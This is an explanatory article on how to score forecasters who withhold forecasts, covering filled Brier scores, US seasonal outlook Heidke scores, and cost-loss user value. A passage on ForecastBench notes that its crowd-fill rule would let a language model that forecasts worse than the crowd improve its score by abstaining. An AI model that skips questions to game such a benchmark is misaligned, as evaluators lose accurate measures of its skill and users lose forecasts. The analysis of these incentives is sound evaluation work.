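Bröcker's result on better-informed forecasters explains when users could recover the lost information. Silence acts as one more label, and it lowers resolution only if it merges days with different frequencies of rain. If the forecaster withholds only the 0.1 forecasts, no such days are merged. If the forecaster withholds both the 0.1 and the 0.5 forecasts, the chance of rain on a silent day is 33%, and the best possible filled score is 0.181. If the forecaster withholds the 0.1 and the 0.9 forecasts, it rains on half of the silent days, and the best possible filled score is 0.25.

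Users may not work out what silence means. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could choose whether to disclose private information to receivers. They disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least without repeated feedback. Users of weather forecasts also have to infer something from a missing forecast, although the forecaster may have no reason to hide bad news, and new users have had no feedback.

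Interpreting silence can also worsen the score. Suppose users have learned to read silence as a 20% chance of rain, and the forecaster then starts staying silent before storms, when the chance is 90%. On those days, a fill of 0.2 has an expected Brier score 0.33 higher than a fill of 0.5. An evaluator who wants to give credit for informative silence should estimate its meaning from an earlier period, score it on a later one, and have evidence that users had learned that meaning.

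### Fixing the fallback beforehand

An evaluator who chooses the fill after seeing the outcomes can make silence look much better than it was. The single value that gives the best score is the observed frequency on the silent days, such as the 0.2 above. If the rules allowed this, a forecaster who withheld one whole group would gain w(p − f)², which is never negative. Forecasters would then do best to withhold their worst-calibrated group, even if it contained a lot of useful information.

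Announcing the fill in advance prevents this, but the fill can still reward or punish a model for not answering. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench*, a benchmark in which language models give probabilities for future events. They required models to answer every question, treated a missing forecast as a model error, and filled it by one of two rules. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, they substituted the human crowd's forecast from the day forecasts were due. On questions generated from datasets, such as whether protests in a country would increase, they substituted 0.5.

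The two rules create opposite incentives. On a market question, a model that forecasts worse than the crowd would improve its score by not answering. The benchmark also scored unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast, so a model that didn't answer would begin with almost no error. On a dataset question, not answering always scores 0.25. If the type of event in question happens 20% of the time, forecasting 20% would score 0.16 on average, so even a model that knows only this base rate has good reason to answer.

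Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some may call the crowd rule "overly-generous", but they did not want models to gain an advantage by copying forecasts from the market websites. The top models answered every question, so the rule did not affect them. For a system that may abstain, the right rule depends on what forecast its users have when it does. Users who can see the market price lose nothing when a less accurate model abstains, but for users who can't see it, the crowd rule credits the model with information they never received.

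A skipped question can also be filled in with a score instead of a forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, uses an accuracy measure that counts unattempted questions as average performance. This compares the forecaster with other forecasters, not with the user's fallback. Suppose the average Brier score on a question is 0.15, the base rate scores 0.25, and a forecaster expects to score 0.20. Skipping the question improves the forecaster's expected score by 0.05, but it leaves users with the base rate, which scores 0.05 worse than the forecast would be expected to.

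Even a base rate can be the wrong substitute for a missing forecast if it covers too broad a set of cases. On Hamill and Juras's two islands, where the event probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16, filling gaps with the pooled base rate of 0.5 makes each day without a forecast appear to worsen the score by 0.117. But islanders who know their own climate lose nothing if the withheld forecast would only have repeated its base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares forecasts with each subset's empirical base rate. Those subset base rates would also be a more suitable substitute when a system abstains, provided users know each question's subset and that subset's base rate.

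### When history and the sample disagree

The cancellation above used the sample's own base rate, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 0.3 every time scores 0.21, while forecasting a historical base rate of 0.2 scores 0.22. (Brier's published figures are twice these because his formula counts the errors for rain and for no rain separately.) Brier argued that forecasters who recognise that a period will be wetter than normal deserve credit, even if they cannot tell one day from another. Filling gaps with 0.3 would give the same credit to a forecaster who withheld their forecasts.

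The cancellation still works with a historical base rate c, provided the evaluator uses c both as the fill and as the reference forecast for skill. The formula becomes

skill = Σ w[(f − c)² − (p − f)²] / [b(1 − b) + (b − c)²],

where the sum again covers only the answered groups. Silent days still contribute nothing, but the value of each answer changes. Suppose that in the past it rained on 40% of days like those in the record of 100, where it rained on 50%. The 0.5 forecasts now contribute 0.003 instead of nothing, because they alerted users to wetter weather than usual, so withholding them raises the filled score from 0.170 to 0.173. Withholding the 0.1 forecasts now costs 0.012 instead of 0.032, because the historical base rate is closer to the 20% of those days that were wet.

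If the fill and the reference have different values, a forecaster that never gives a forecast has a skill other than zero. With a fill of 0.4 and a reference of 0.5, its skill is −4%. With the two reversed, it is +4%. Real base rates can shift by more than the 0.1 difference in this example. In the US seasonal outlooks that Wilks (2000) studied in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, warm seasons occurred about 49% of the time at the shortest range, compared with a historical frequency of one third.

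A base rate from independent data is also preferable for statistical reasons. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that skill measured against such a base rate remains proper, because the reference score is a constant. If the base rate comes from the sample, the reference score depends on the same outcomes as the forecasts' errors, and the skill score is proper only in the limit of large samples.

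The sample's base rate also fits its own data too well. With n independent cases and a true probability q, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q)(1 − 1/n). For ten cases, that is 10% lower, and so better, than the expected score from always forecasting q. Filling in withheld forecasts with the sample's base rate therefore makes withholding look better than it should. Hamill and Juras warn that this overfitting also leads evaluators to underestimate forecast skill. When historical data are scarce, they suggest estimating the base rate from cases other than those being scored. Halley Gotway (2020), in *About the BSS of ensemble forecast*, explains that the verification package MET reports skill against both an external base rate and the sample's own, which makes the difference easy to check.

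The fallback doesn't have to be the same every day. Let r be the fallback forecast for a given day and y the outcome. Then

skill = Σ [(r − y)² − (p − y)²] / Σ (r − y)²,

where the sum on top covers the answered days and the one below covers all days. The forecaster cannot change the lower sum by withholding forecasts. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports general agreement among verifiers that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. The same paper adds that a weighted combination of the base rate and persistence is more accurate than either alone, but that this finding has had little effect on practice. If users could easily make such a forecast themselves, filling gaps with the plain base rate would overstate what they lose when the forecaster is silent.

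## How US seasonal outlooks score areas with no forecast

The Climate Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, issues outlooks for average temperature and total precipitation across the country for coming three-month seasons. It publishes both an answered-only score and a filled score for these outlooks. Large parts of the map often have no forecast, and the two scores can then differ widely.

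For each place, the Center sorts the seasons of a 30-year base period into three equal groups (below, near and above normal), so each category has a historical frequency of one third. Wilks explains that in the format that began in December 1994, forecasters depart from these frequencies by raising the probability of one category. If that category is above or below normal, they take the same amount from the opposite category and leave near normal at one third. A 50% chance of a cold season therefore implies a 33% chance of a near-normal one and a 17% chance of a warm one, so a single number on the map conveys all three.

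The Climate Prediction Center marks an area "EC", for equal chances, when it cannot determine a favoured category. This is more informative than most abstentions because users know which fallback to use. If the forecasters believe the three categories are equally likely, equal chances is their forecast. It is a withheld forecast only if they had some reason to favour one category and marked the area EC anyway. The map looks the same in both cases. Equal chances was by far the most common forecast in the 1995 to 1998 outlooks that Wilks studied.

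### Two versions of the Heidke score

To score a map, the Center divides the country into squares and counts a hit wherever the favoured category occurred. The Heidke skill score compares the hits with the third that a random guesser would expect. For H hits in T squares, it is

100 × (H − T/3) / (T − T/3).

The score is 100 if every square is a hit, 0 if a third of them are, and −50 if none are.

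A square marked equal chances has no favoured category, so it cannot be a hit or a miss. *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, a post on a blog that the Center's forecasters contribute to, describes two ways to handle these squares. The issued-area score leaves them out, while the all-area score counts each as a third of a hit, which amounts to scoring them at the base rate.

A technical note from the Climate Prediction Center shows how the two are related. Suppose that T₁ of the T squares have a forecast and that H₁ of those are hits. Then

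issued-area score = 100 × (H₁ − T₁/3) / (2T₁/3).

For the all-area score, the blank squares add (T − T₁)/3 hits. They also add (T − T₁)/3 to the hits expected by chance, so the two amounts cancel and

all-area score = 100 × (H₁ − T₁/3) / (2T/3).

Only the denominators differ, and their ratio is T₁/T, the coverage. Therefore

all-area score = issued-area score × coverage.

This is the same cancellation that removed days with no forecast from the filled Brier score. It also limits the all-area score, so forecasters who cover 60% of the map can score at most 60, even if every forecast is correct.

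*Updating CPC T2M Observational Verification Dataset* (Halpert, 2022) works through the temperature outlook for the winter of 2019–20. Of the map's 232 squares, 153 had a forecast, and 124 of those forecasts were correct. Chance would have given 51 correct forecasts, so the issued-area score was 100 × (124 − 51)/(153 − 51), or 71.6. Coverage was 66%, which gives an all-area score of 47.2.

The table compares that winter with the scores for 2026 in the Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications* and *Alaska Seasonal Forecast Verification*.

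| Outlook | Issued-area score | Coverage | All-area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous US temperature, December 2019 to February 2020 | 71.6 | 65.9% | 47.2 |
| Contiguous US temperature, May to July 2026 | 50.0 | 86.6% | 43.3 |
| Contiguous US precipitation, May to July 2026 | 17.2 | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Alaska precipitation, April to June 2026 | 80.9 | 35.4% | 28.7 |
| Alaska temperature, April to June 2026 | −23.6 | 47.1% | −11.1 |

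The Alaska precipitation outlook has the best issued-area score of the five. The forecasters were right in about 87% of the area they forecast, but they left almost two thirds of the state blank, so the outlook's all-area score is lower than those of both temperature outlooks for the contiguous states. The Alaska temperature outlook was right in only about 18% of its forecast area, which is worse than guessing. The blank squares bring its negative score closer to zero, so its all-area score looks better than its issued-area score.

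A single season's score, in either version, is weak evidence of skill. Wilks notes that a US outlook map typically has three or fewer major features, so neighbouring squares tend to be right or wrong together. A score of 80.9 may come from one or two correct forecasts for large regions.

### Caution and risk

Suppose the forecasters had issued forecasts in the winter of 2019–20 only for the 50 squares they were surest of, and 45 of those had been right. The issued-area score would have risen from 71.6 to 85, but coverage would have fallen to 22% and the all-area score from 47.2 to 18. Users would have received 79 fewer correct forecasts and 24 fewer wrong ones.

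The two versions give forecasters different incentives to fill in a square. Adding one raises the expected issued-area score only if its chance of being right is higher than the average for the squares already on the map. In the actual winter outlook that average was 81%, so a forecaster who was 60% sure of one more square would have expected to lower the score by adding it. Adding a square raises the expected all-area score whenever its chance of being right is above one third, because a correct forecast gains two thirds of a hit over equal chances and a wrong one loses a third.

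*Seasonal Verification Part 2* acknowledges this difference, describing the issued-area score as favouring caution and the all-area score as favouring risk. Favouring risk can be a fault too. Suppose the forecasters had thought one category slightly more likely than the others, at 36%, in each of the 79 blank squares on that winter's map. Filling in all 79 would have raised the expected all-area score from 47.2 to 48.6, though about 51 of the new forecasts would have been wrong. The issued-area score would have dropped from 71.6 to the same 48.6.

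How the map presents those extra forecasts determines whether they would help anyone. A user who sees "36%" knows that the evidence is slight, but if the map shows only a patch of red for "warm", the user may take it as seriously as a forecast made with 90% confidence. The Heidke score also treats 36% and 90% forecasts the same, because it uses only the favoured category and not its probability.

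### The official performance measure

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the Weather Service, uses the issued-area version as an official performance measure for its seasonal temperature outlooks. NOAA's *FY 2006 Annual Performance Plan* excludes areas marked equal chances from the calculation. The measure is an average over 48 consecutive overlapping seasons, or four years of monthly outlooks. The score was 20 in fiscal year 2001, 18 in 2002, and 17 in 2003 and 2004. The target for 2005 and 2006 was 18. NOAA considered 20 "quite good" because it meant being right in almost half of the places with a forecast.

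The measure was originally called a "cumulative skill score". *Appendix B*, the Department of Commerce's list of changed performance measures, records that the department added the words "computed over the regions where predictions are made" and explains that the new wording "narrows the scope of the measure". The calculation probably did not change, because NOAA was already leaving out equal-chances areas when it reported its result for 2001.

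NOAA's *U.S. Temperature Forecasts Skill 2.0*, updated in April 2024, still uses the same rule. It defines the measure as skill in the regions where the Center makes predictions, again averaged over 48 months. The definition sets no minimum coverage, so the official figure alone does not show how much of the country the forecasts covered.

The 2.0 in the title refers to a new set of observations. Halpert, then the Center's deputy director, explained that a large increase in stations, particularly in the previous five to seven years, had given the old observations a cold bias. Rescoring the same outlook for March to May 2020 with the new data raised its Heidke score from 6.6 to 28.9. The Center planned to switch at the start of fiscal year 2023, so official scores from before and after that date are comparable only if they use the same observations.

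A warming climate also makes high scores easier to get. In the outlooks that Wilks studied, 49% of seasons were warm. A forecaster who marked the entire map "above normal" every time would have scored about 24 in either version, with full coverage, without knowing how one season differed from another. Counting a blank square as a third of a hit assumes that the three categories are still equally likely, which they were not in those years.

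### Did forecasters adjust their coverage?

In *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative*, Livezey (2004) criticised the Center's use of the Heidke score from within the Weather Service. He argued that forecasters could manipulate the score to their advantage in several ways, and that its rewards and penalties did not depend on the size of the error or the difficulty of the forecast. The Center and others defended the score as long established and familiar to its users. Livezey replied that the Center could easily calculate the Gerrity score for its whole digital record, and that its customers generally did not understand the Heidke score.

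The alternative he recommended, the Gerrity score, gives more credit for harder forecasts and larger penalties for larger errors. When the three categories are equally likely, a correct forecast of above or below normal scores 1.25 and a correct forecast of near normal scores 0.5. An error of one category loses 0.25, and an error of two categories loses 1. Random guessing averages zero. The Gerrity score accounts for the size of errors, but forecasters still have an incentive to leave squares blank if the average covers only squares with a forecast.

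Livezey's criticism concerns what the score makes possible, which is not evidence that forecasters did it. Some evidence about their coverage comes from O'Lenic, Unger and colleagues (2008), in *Regional and Seasonal Improvements in the Skill and Value of CPC 3-Month Outlooks*. They compared the official outlooks for 1995–2004 with those from a statistical method that combined the same forecasting tools the forecasters had used. The method favoured a category much more often than the forecasters did:

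| Season | Extra coverage for temperature (percentage points) | Extra coverage for precipitation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 11 | 8 |
| Summer | 31 | 18 |
| Autumn | 40 | 16 |
| Winter | 55 | 20 |

The average Heidke score also rose, from 22 to 24 for temperature and from 8.8 to 12.1 for precipitation. These results somewhat overstate the method's skill, because O'Lenic and colleagues tested it on the same years they had used to develop it. Even so, the official forecasters seem to have left blank many areas where their own tools gave some reason to favour a category.

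Forecasters trying to raise the issued-area score would leave such gaps, but so would forecasters who were cautious or who underestimated the warming trend. There is good evidence that forecasters underestimated the trend. O'Lenic and colleagues attribute part of the extra temperature coverage to the trend, which is stronger in temperature than in precipitation. *Seasonal Verification Part 3*, which covers outlooks from 1995 to 2014, reports that when forecasters gave a 37% chance of above-normal temperatures, such temperatures occurred almost half the time. Forecasters who underestimate the chance of warmth will, in good faith, mark some areas as equal chances when a warm season is the most likely outcome.

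The Center's decisions generally favoured wider coverage. O'Lenic and colleagues at the Center called reducing the equal-chances area "highly desirable" and noted that users are quite sensitive to how much of the map has a forecast. The Center began using the statistical method in its operational outlooks in early 2006. According to its technical note deriving the coverage identity, the Center also increased the number of forecasts by lowering the cut-off at which one tool's output counted as a forecast, partly because it wanted coverage of about 60%.

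Some forecasters may still have left doubtful areas blank with the official measure in mind. To find out, an investigator would need a record, made before the season began, of the probabilities forecasters privately held for those areas.

### Scoring the stated probabilities

The Center also calculates a ranked probability skill score, which uses the probabilities that the Heidke score ignores. The calculation begins by adding up the probabilities from the coldest category to the warmest. *Seasonal Verification Part 3* gives the example of a forecast with a 27% chance of below normal, 33% of near normal and 40% of above normal. The running totals are 0.27, 0.60 and 1. If the season turns out warm, the corresponding totals for the outcome are 0, 0 and 1, and the ranked probability score is the sum of the squared differences:

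0.27² + 0.60² + 0² = 0.433.

The score is the sum of two Brier scores, one for the event "below normal" and one for "below or near normal", so lower is better and the score is strictly proper. For each possible outcome, the table compares the score of this forecast with that of a forecast of equal chances.

| Outcome | Score of the 27/33/40 forecast | Score of equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Above normal | 0.433 | 0.556 |
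| Near normal | 0.233 | 0.222 |
| Below normal | 0.693 | 0.556 |

A forecast that favours a warm season scores much worse if the season is cold than if it is near normal, because cold is two categories away from warm. Under the Heidke score, both outcomes would be misses.

If the stated probabilities are correct, the forecast's expected score is 0.437, compared with 0.446 for equal chances. Its skill relative to equal chances is only 2%. Skill this low is normal for seasonal outlooks, because high skill requires probabilities close to 0 or 1 and the climate is rarely that predictable months ahead.

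This score also treats weak forecasts more sensibly than either version of the Heidke score. If a forecaster raises the probability of a warm season by d above one third, lowers that of a cold season by the same amount, and the resulting probabilities are correct, the expected improvement over equal chances is 2d². A forecast of 36% for a warm season then improves the score by 0.0014, and a forecast of 60% improves it by 0.14, a hundred times as much. Under the all-area Heidke score, the second forecast would be worth only ten times as much as the first. A forecaster who believes the probability is 36% but states 60% should expect to score 0.11 worse than equal chances, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate to fill the map. They also have no reason to hide a weak signal, provided the average covers the whole map.

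Outlooks with a low ranked probability skill score can still contain useful information. Wilks found very little skill by this measure in the 1995–98 outlooks, mainly because they were too cold and too dry overall. Yet warm seasons became steadily more common as the stated probability of warmth rose, which means the temperature outlooks had substantial resolution. Wilks therefore thought the skill score understated their potential value to users.

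## What a withheld forecast costs a user

A missing forecast can harm one user a lot and another not at all, depending on what each would have done with it. Meteorologists usually study such differences with the cost-loss model, a simplified description of a decision. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to work by Anders Ångström in 1922.

### Deciding whether to protect

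In the cost-loss model, a user can pay a cost C to protect against an event. Without protection, the user loses L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for $300, and rain on uncovered concrete would do $1,000 of damage. If the chance of rain is q, leaving the concrete uncovered costs q × $1,000 on average, so the builder should cover it when q is above 0.3. In general, users should protect themselves when the probability of the event exceeds C/L, their cost-loss ratio. A builder who has to pay $700 for the same cover should use it only when the chance of rain is above 0.7.

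Users who know only the base rate b have two options. They can always protect, at a cost of C per day, or never protect, at an average cost of bL, and they choose whichever is cheaper. Users with perfect forecasts would protect only before the event, at an average cost of bC. Relative economic value places the actual forecasts on a scale between these two:

relative economic value = (expense with base rate − expense with forecasts) / (expense with base rate − expense with perfect forecasts).

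Perfect forecasts have a value of 1, and forecasts that save nothing have a value of 0. A negative value means the user would have done better with the base rate.

The table shows what the two builders would have spent over the 100 days in the earlier record. Rain followed 8 of the 40 forecasts of 0.1, 15 of the 30 forecasts of 0.5, and 27 of the 30 forecasts of 0.9.

| Information used | Builder who pays $300 | Builder who pays $700 |
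|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | $30,000 (always covers) | $50,000 (never covers) |
| Perfect forecasts | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| All the forecasts | $26,000 | $44,000 |
| The forecasts without the 0.1s | $30,000 | $44,000 |

The complete forecasts save the first builder $4,000 out of a possible $15,000, a value of 0.27. All of that saving comes from leaving the concrete uncovered on the 40 days with a forecast of 0.1. If the forecaster gives no forecast on those days, this builder uses the base rate of 0.5, covers the concrete every day and gets no value from the remaining forecasts. The second builder gets a value of 0.40 with or without the 0.1 forecasts, because when protection costs $700 this builder makes the same decision at a chance of 0.1 as at 0.5.

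### A measured value curve

The value of real forecasts also varies widely between users. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of whether more than 1 millimetre of precipitation would fall in 24 hours. The forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single run of the model, which gives only a yes or no, had a value of up to 0.4 for users with a C/L of about 0.3, but no value for users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6.

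Value is highest when C/L equals the base rate, because a user who knows only the base rate then has no reason to prefer protecting to not protecting. For yes/no forecasts, this maximum equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. When C/L is near 0 or 1, always protecting or never protecting, respectively, is already close to the best policy, and even occasional wrong forecasts can cost more than the correct ones save.

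Probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble were more valuable than the single run for every user who could benefit, and they benefited a wider range of users. A yes/no forecast in effect applies the same probability threshold for everyone, whereas users who receive a probability can choose their own. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, found that for many users the ensemble's probabilities were more valuable than even a yes/no forecast made for a shorter time ahead.

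### Which users does silence hurt?

Withholding a forecast can hurt users only if it changes what they do. When a user relies on a fallback of r instead of a forecast of p, the decision changes only if C/L lies between p and r. With a fallback of 0.5, withholding the 0.1 forecasts affects users whose C/L is between 0.1 and 0.5, and withholding the 0.9 forecasts affects those whose C/L is between 0.5 and 0.9.

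The change can raise or lower users' expenses, depending on f, the observed frequency on the silent days. When the withheld forecast is below the fallback, the affected users pay C for protection instead of losing fL on average, so their expense rises by C − fL per silent day. For the first builder, that is $300 − $200, or $100 a day, which accounts for the whole $4,000 over 40 days.

When forecasts are reliable, f equals p, and withholding a forecast hurts every user whose C/L lies between that forecast and the fallback. The 0.1 forecasts were not reliable, because it rained on 20% of those days. A builder with a C/L of 0.15 who trusted them would have left the concrete uncovered, saving $150 a day but losing $200 a day on average. The complete forecasts have a value of −0.27 for this builder, and withholding the 0.1s raises it to 0. Withholding them therefore helps users with a C/L between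 0.1 and 0.2 and hurts those between 0.2 and 0.5.

Some published value curves would not show this benefit. Richardson's curve for the ensemble is calculated as if each user had acted on the threshold that would have worked best, and Palmer and Richardson call a measure of this kind "potential economic value". With that threshold, the builder with a C/L of 0.15 would cover the concrete every day, for a value of 0 instead of −0.27. An evaluator who wants to know whether withholding forecasts protected users from bad advice has to calculate what happened to users who took the forecasts at face value.

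Withheld forecasts may have hurt users of the US seasonal outlooks. *An Evaluation of the 10 Years of Seasonal Climate Outlooks*, by Meyer, Hemauer and colleagues, analyzes 4,368 temperature outlooks for three areas covering Wisconsin, issued between December 1994 and October 2004. Forecasters marked 64.5% of them "equal chances", including 97% of those for April to June. Above-normal temperatures often followed equal-chances outlooks for the seasons from late summer to late winter, and Meyer and colleagues concluded that forecasters had missed many opportunities to predict them. If the forecasters could have justified a 50% chance of warmth, withholding that forecast would have hurt users with a C/L between 0.33 and 0.50 who relied on the historical frequency. But frequent warmth doesn't prove that forecasters could have identified the warm seasons in advance.

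### A proper score as an average over users

An evaluator who does not know who the users are can average over many possible users. Every proper score for yes/no events is such an average, and proper scores differ only in how much weight they give to users with each C/L. Schervish proved this in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to forecasts of quantities such as wind speed.

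The averaging starts with a score for one user, which Ehm and colleagues call an elementary score. Set the loss L to 1 and write θ for the user's C/L. The score is the expense that a perfect forecast would have avoided:

- If the user protects and the event doesn't happen, the score is θ, the wasted cost of protection.
- If the user doesn't protect and the event happens, the score is 1 − θ, because even a perfect forecast would have left the user paying θ for protection.
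- If the user made the right decision, the score is 0.

Now suppose that users are spread evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1 and all receive a forecast of p. Those with θ below p protect. If the event doesn't happen, their wasted costs add up to

∫₀ᵖ θ dθ = p²/2.

If the event does happen, the users with θ above p are unprotected, and their avoidable losses add up to

∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)²/2.

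These are half the Brier scores for the two outcomes, so the Brier score is twice the average avoidable expense of evenly spread users.

The same calculation gives the average cost of silence. For a group of withheld forecasts p with observed frequency f and fallback b, the average extra expense per silent day is

½[(f − b)² − (p − f)²].

The filled Brier score rises by exactly twice the average extra expense per silent day, multiplied by the group's share of all days. For the 0.1 forecasts, the average extra expense is 0.04 per silent day, or 0.016 per day over the whole record, so the filled score rises by 0.032. The filled score thus measures what silence costs evenly spread users who all rely on the base rate.

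Other proper scores correspond to different groups of users. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, derives Schervish's result for one person who doesn't yet know which decisions a forecast will inform. The weight on each C/L is the probability of facing a decision with that ratio, multiplied by the expected stakes of such a decision. A rare high-stakes decision can therefore count as much as a common low-stakes one. If every range of C/L has some weight, the score is strictly proper.

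The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so it gives a user with a C/L of 0.05 about five times the weight of one with a C/L of 0.5. The spherical score, another strictly proper score, gives the most weight to users near 0.5. Plain accuracy, which rounds every forecast to yes or no at 0.5, puts all its weight on the user whose C/L is 0.5. The threshold score for answers to questions also represents one user, because it is a rescaled elementary score apart from a term that depends only on correctness (Moon, 2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*).

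Because the Brier score weights all users equally, Brier skill measures the share of the possible savings that users achieve as a group. In the record, evenly spread users have an average avoidable expense of 0.125 with the base rate and 0.085 with the forecasts. They save 0.040 of a possible 0.125, or 32%, which is the Brier skill found earlier. Palmer and Richardson describe this as the average value over all cost-loss ratios, but to get the right answer an evaluator has to add up the savings before dividing by the total possible savings. Averaging the height of the value curve instead gives 21%, because it counts a user who could save very little as much as one who could save a lot.

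### The Murphy diagram

An average over all users can hide the ones who lose most. A Murphy diagram avoids this by plotting the average elementary score against θ, so that each point on the curve shows how well the forecasts served one type of user, with lower scores being better. The area under the curve is half the Brier score. Ehm and colleagues trace the approach to Thompson and Brier in 1955, but named the diagram after Murphy, who distinguished several related plots in 1977.

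The table gives points on four such curves for the 100-day record. Each figure is the average avoidable expense per day as a share of L.

| Forecasts | C/L = 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | Twice the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.250 |
| All the forecasts | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.170 |
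| 0.1 forecasts withheld | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.202 |
| 0.9 forecasts withheld | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.218 |

Withholding the 0.1 forecasts moves the left half of the curve back to the base-rate curve and leaves the right half unchanged. Withholding the 0.9 forecasts moves only the right half back. The two filled Brier scores, 0.202 and 0.218, differ only slightly, but completely different users are worse off in each case.

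If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. For a finite set of forecasts, an evaluator can check for it by comparing the curves at the probabilities the forecasters stated, including the values just to the left of any jumps. Dominance may be uncommon in practice. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters on 21 events, using artificial data designed to resemble a public forecasting survey, and found it in only three of the 45 pairs. For every other pair, the ranking depends on how much weight the score gives to different users.

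They also compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model based on interest rates. Both gave probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, and the comparison covered 186 quarters. The survey had a lower curve at every C/L, but the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain only for users with a low C/L. The survey probably did better partly because the forecasters had news from during the quarter, which the model lacked.

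Ehm and colleagues explain that no similarly simple family of users appears to exist for forecasts with three or more categories. If the categories are ordered, evaluators can instead divide the forecast into yes/no events, as the ranked probability score does. For amounts of rain, Palmer and Richardson use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible rainfall threshold, so it covers users who care about different amounts.

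### Real users and rare events

Real users are probably not evenly spread. Richardson reports estimates of C/L from several studies:

| Decision | C/L |
|---|---|
| Protecting drying raisins | 0.03 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Loading extra aircraft fuel | 0.01–0.12 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

There are few such studies, but Richardson notes that general economic considerations also suggest low ratios are more common than high ones. *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts* (Wilks, 2001) proposed plotting value over the full range of C/L, so that readers can look up the part that applies to them.

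Low ratios matter most when the event is rare. Richardson gives the example of five-day forecasts of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. The Brier skill was only 0.06, but the forecasts had a value of about 0.6 for the users who benefited most, whose C/L was very low. The Brier score weights all ratios equally, including the many for which the forecasts could make little difference, so these users had little effect on it.

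The filled Brier score weights all cost/loss ratios (C/L) equally, so it can greatly understate the loss from withholding a forecast of a rare event. Suppose the base rate is 0.02 and a forecaster withholds a correct forecast of 0.2. Users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1 lose an average of 0.016L. A user with a C/L of 0.05 would have protected after the forecast but doesn't at the base rate, and so loses 0.2L − 0.05L = 0.15L, more than nine times as much. If most users are like this one, an evaluator should give more weight to low ratios or report the loss for those users separately.

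### When C/L does not describe the decision

Protection rarely prevents the whole loss. In Levinstein's example, Alice decides whether to carry an umbrella. In the rain, her loss is 1 with an umbrella and 4 without one. On a dry day, it is 2 with an umbrella and 0 without one. Carrying the umbrella therefore adds 2 to her loss when it is dry and reduces it by 3 when it rains, so she should carry it when the chance of rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. Richardson shows that this calculation works for any decision with two actions and two outcomes. The threshold replaces C/L in the formula for value, which otherwise stays the same.

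People who dislike risk may act at a lower probability than money alone would justify. The first builder might cover the concrete at a 20% chance of rain if a $1,000 loss would put the business in trouble. Richardson handles this by replacing costs with utilities, numbers that represent how strongly the user prefers each outcome. Users don't need to know their exact costs, because an evaluator can work out the utilities by asking them to choose between certain and uncertain outcomes. This change in threshold may move a user into or out of the group that a withheld forecast affects.

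Hydrologists have gone beyond yes/no decisions because a reservoir manager usually chooses how much water to release. Laugesen and colleagues (2023) criticise relative economic value for being limited to yes/no decisions, the cost-loss model and risk-neutral users. Their alternative, relative utility value, keeps the scale from the reference forecast to perfect information but lets users define their own decision, damages and attitude to risk. To measure the effect of withholding a forecast, an evaluator would also have to specify what the manager does when no forecast arrives.

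A user's attitude to risk can also change which forecasts matter most. Matte and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, evaluated river-flow forecasts one to five days ahead for a risk-averse decision maker. The forecasts' value depended closely on how reliable they were for the highest flows. For this user, a system that answers on ordinary days but declines when a flood is possible could lose most of its value while keeping high coverage.

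The model also assumes that protecting doesn't change whether the event happens. This is reasonable for rain and concrete but less so for epidemics, where protective measures can slow the spread. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) adapts the cost-loss approach to epidemic forecasts and gives them a negative value when decisions based on historical frequencies would have cost less. That comparison can identify forecasts worth withholding, but a useful forecast may look wrong afterwards if public measures prevent the predicted outbreak.

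### When users do not follow the rule

The formula for value assumes that users act at the right probability. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* shows how much value users can lose by acting at the wrong one. The forecasts gave the probability, six days ahead, that temperatures about 1.5 kilometres above Europe would be more than 4°C above normal. A user with a C/L of 0.1 got a value of 0.4 by acting whenever the probability was at least 10%, but no value by acting only when it was above 50%.

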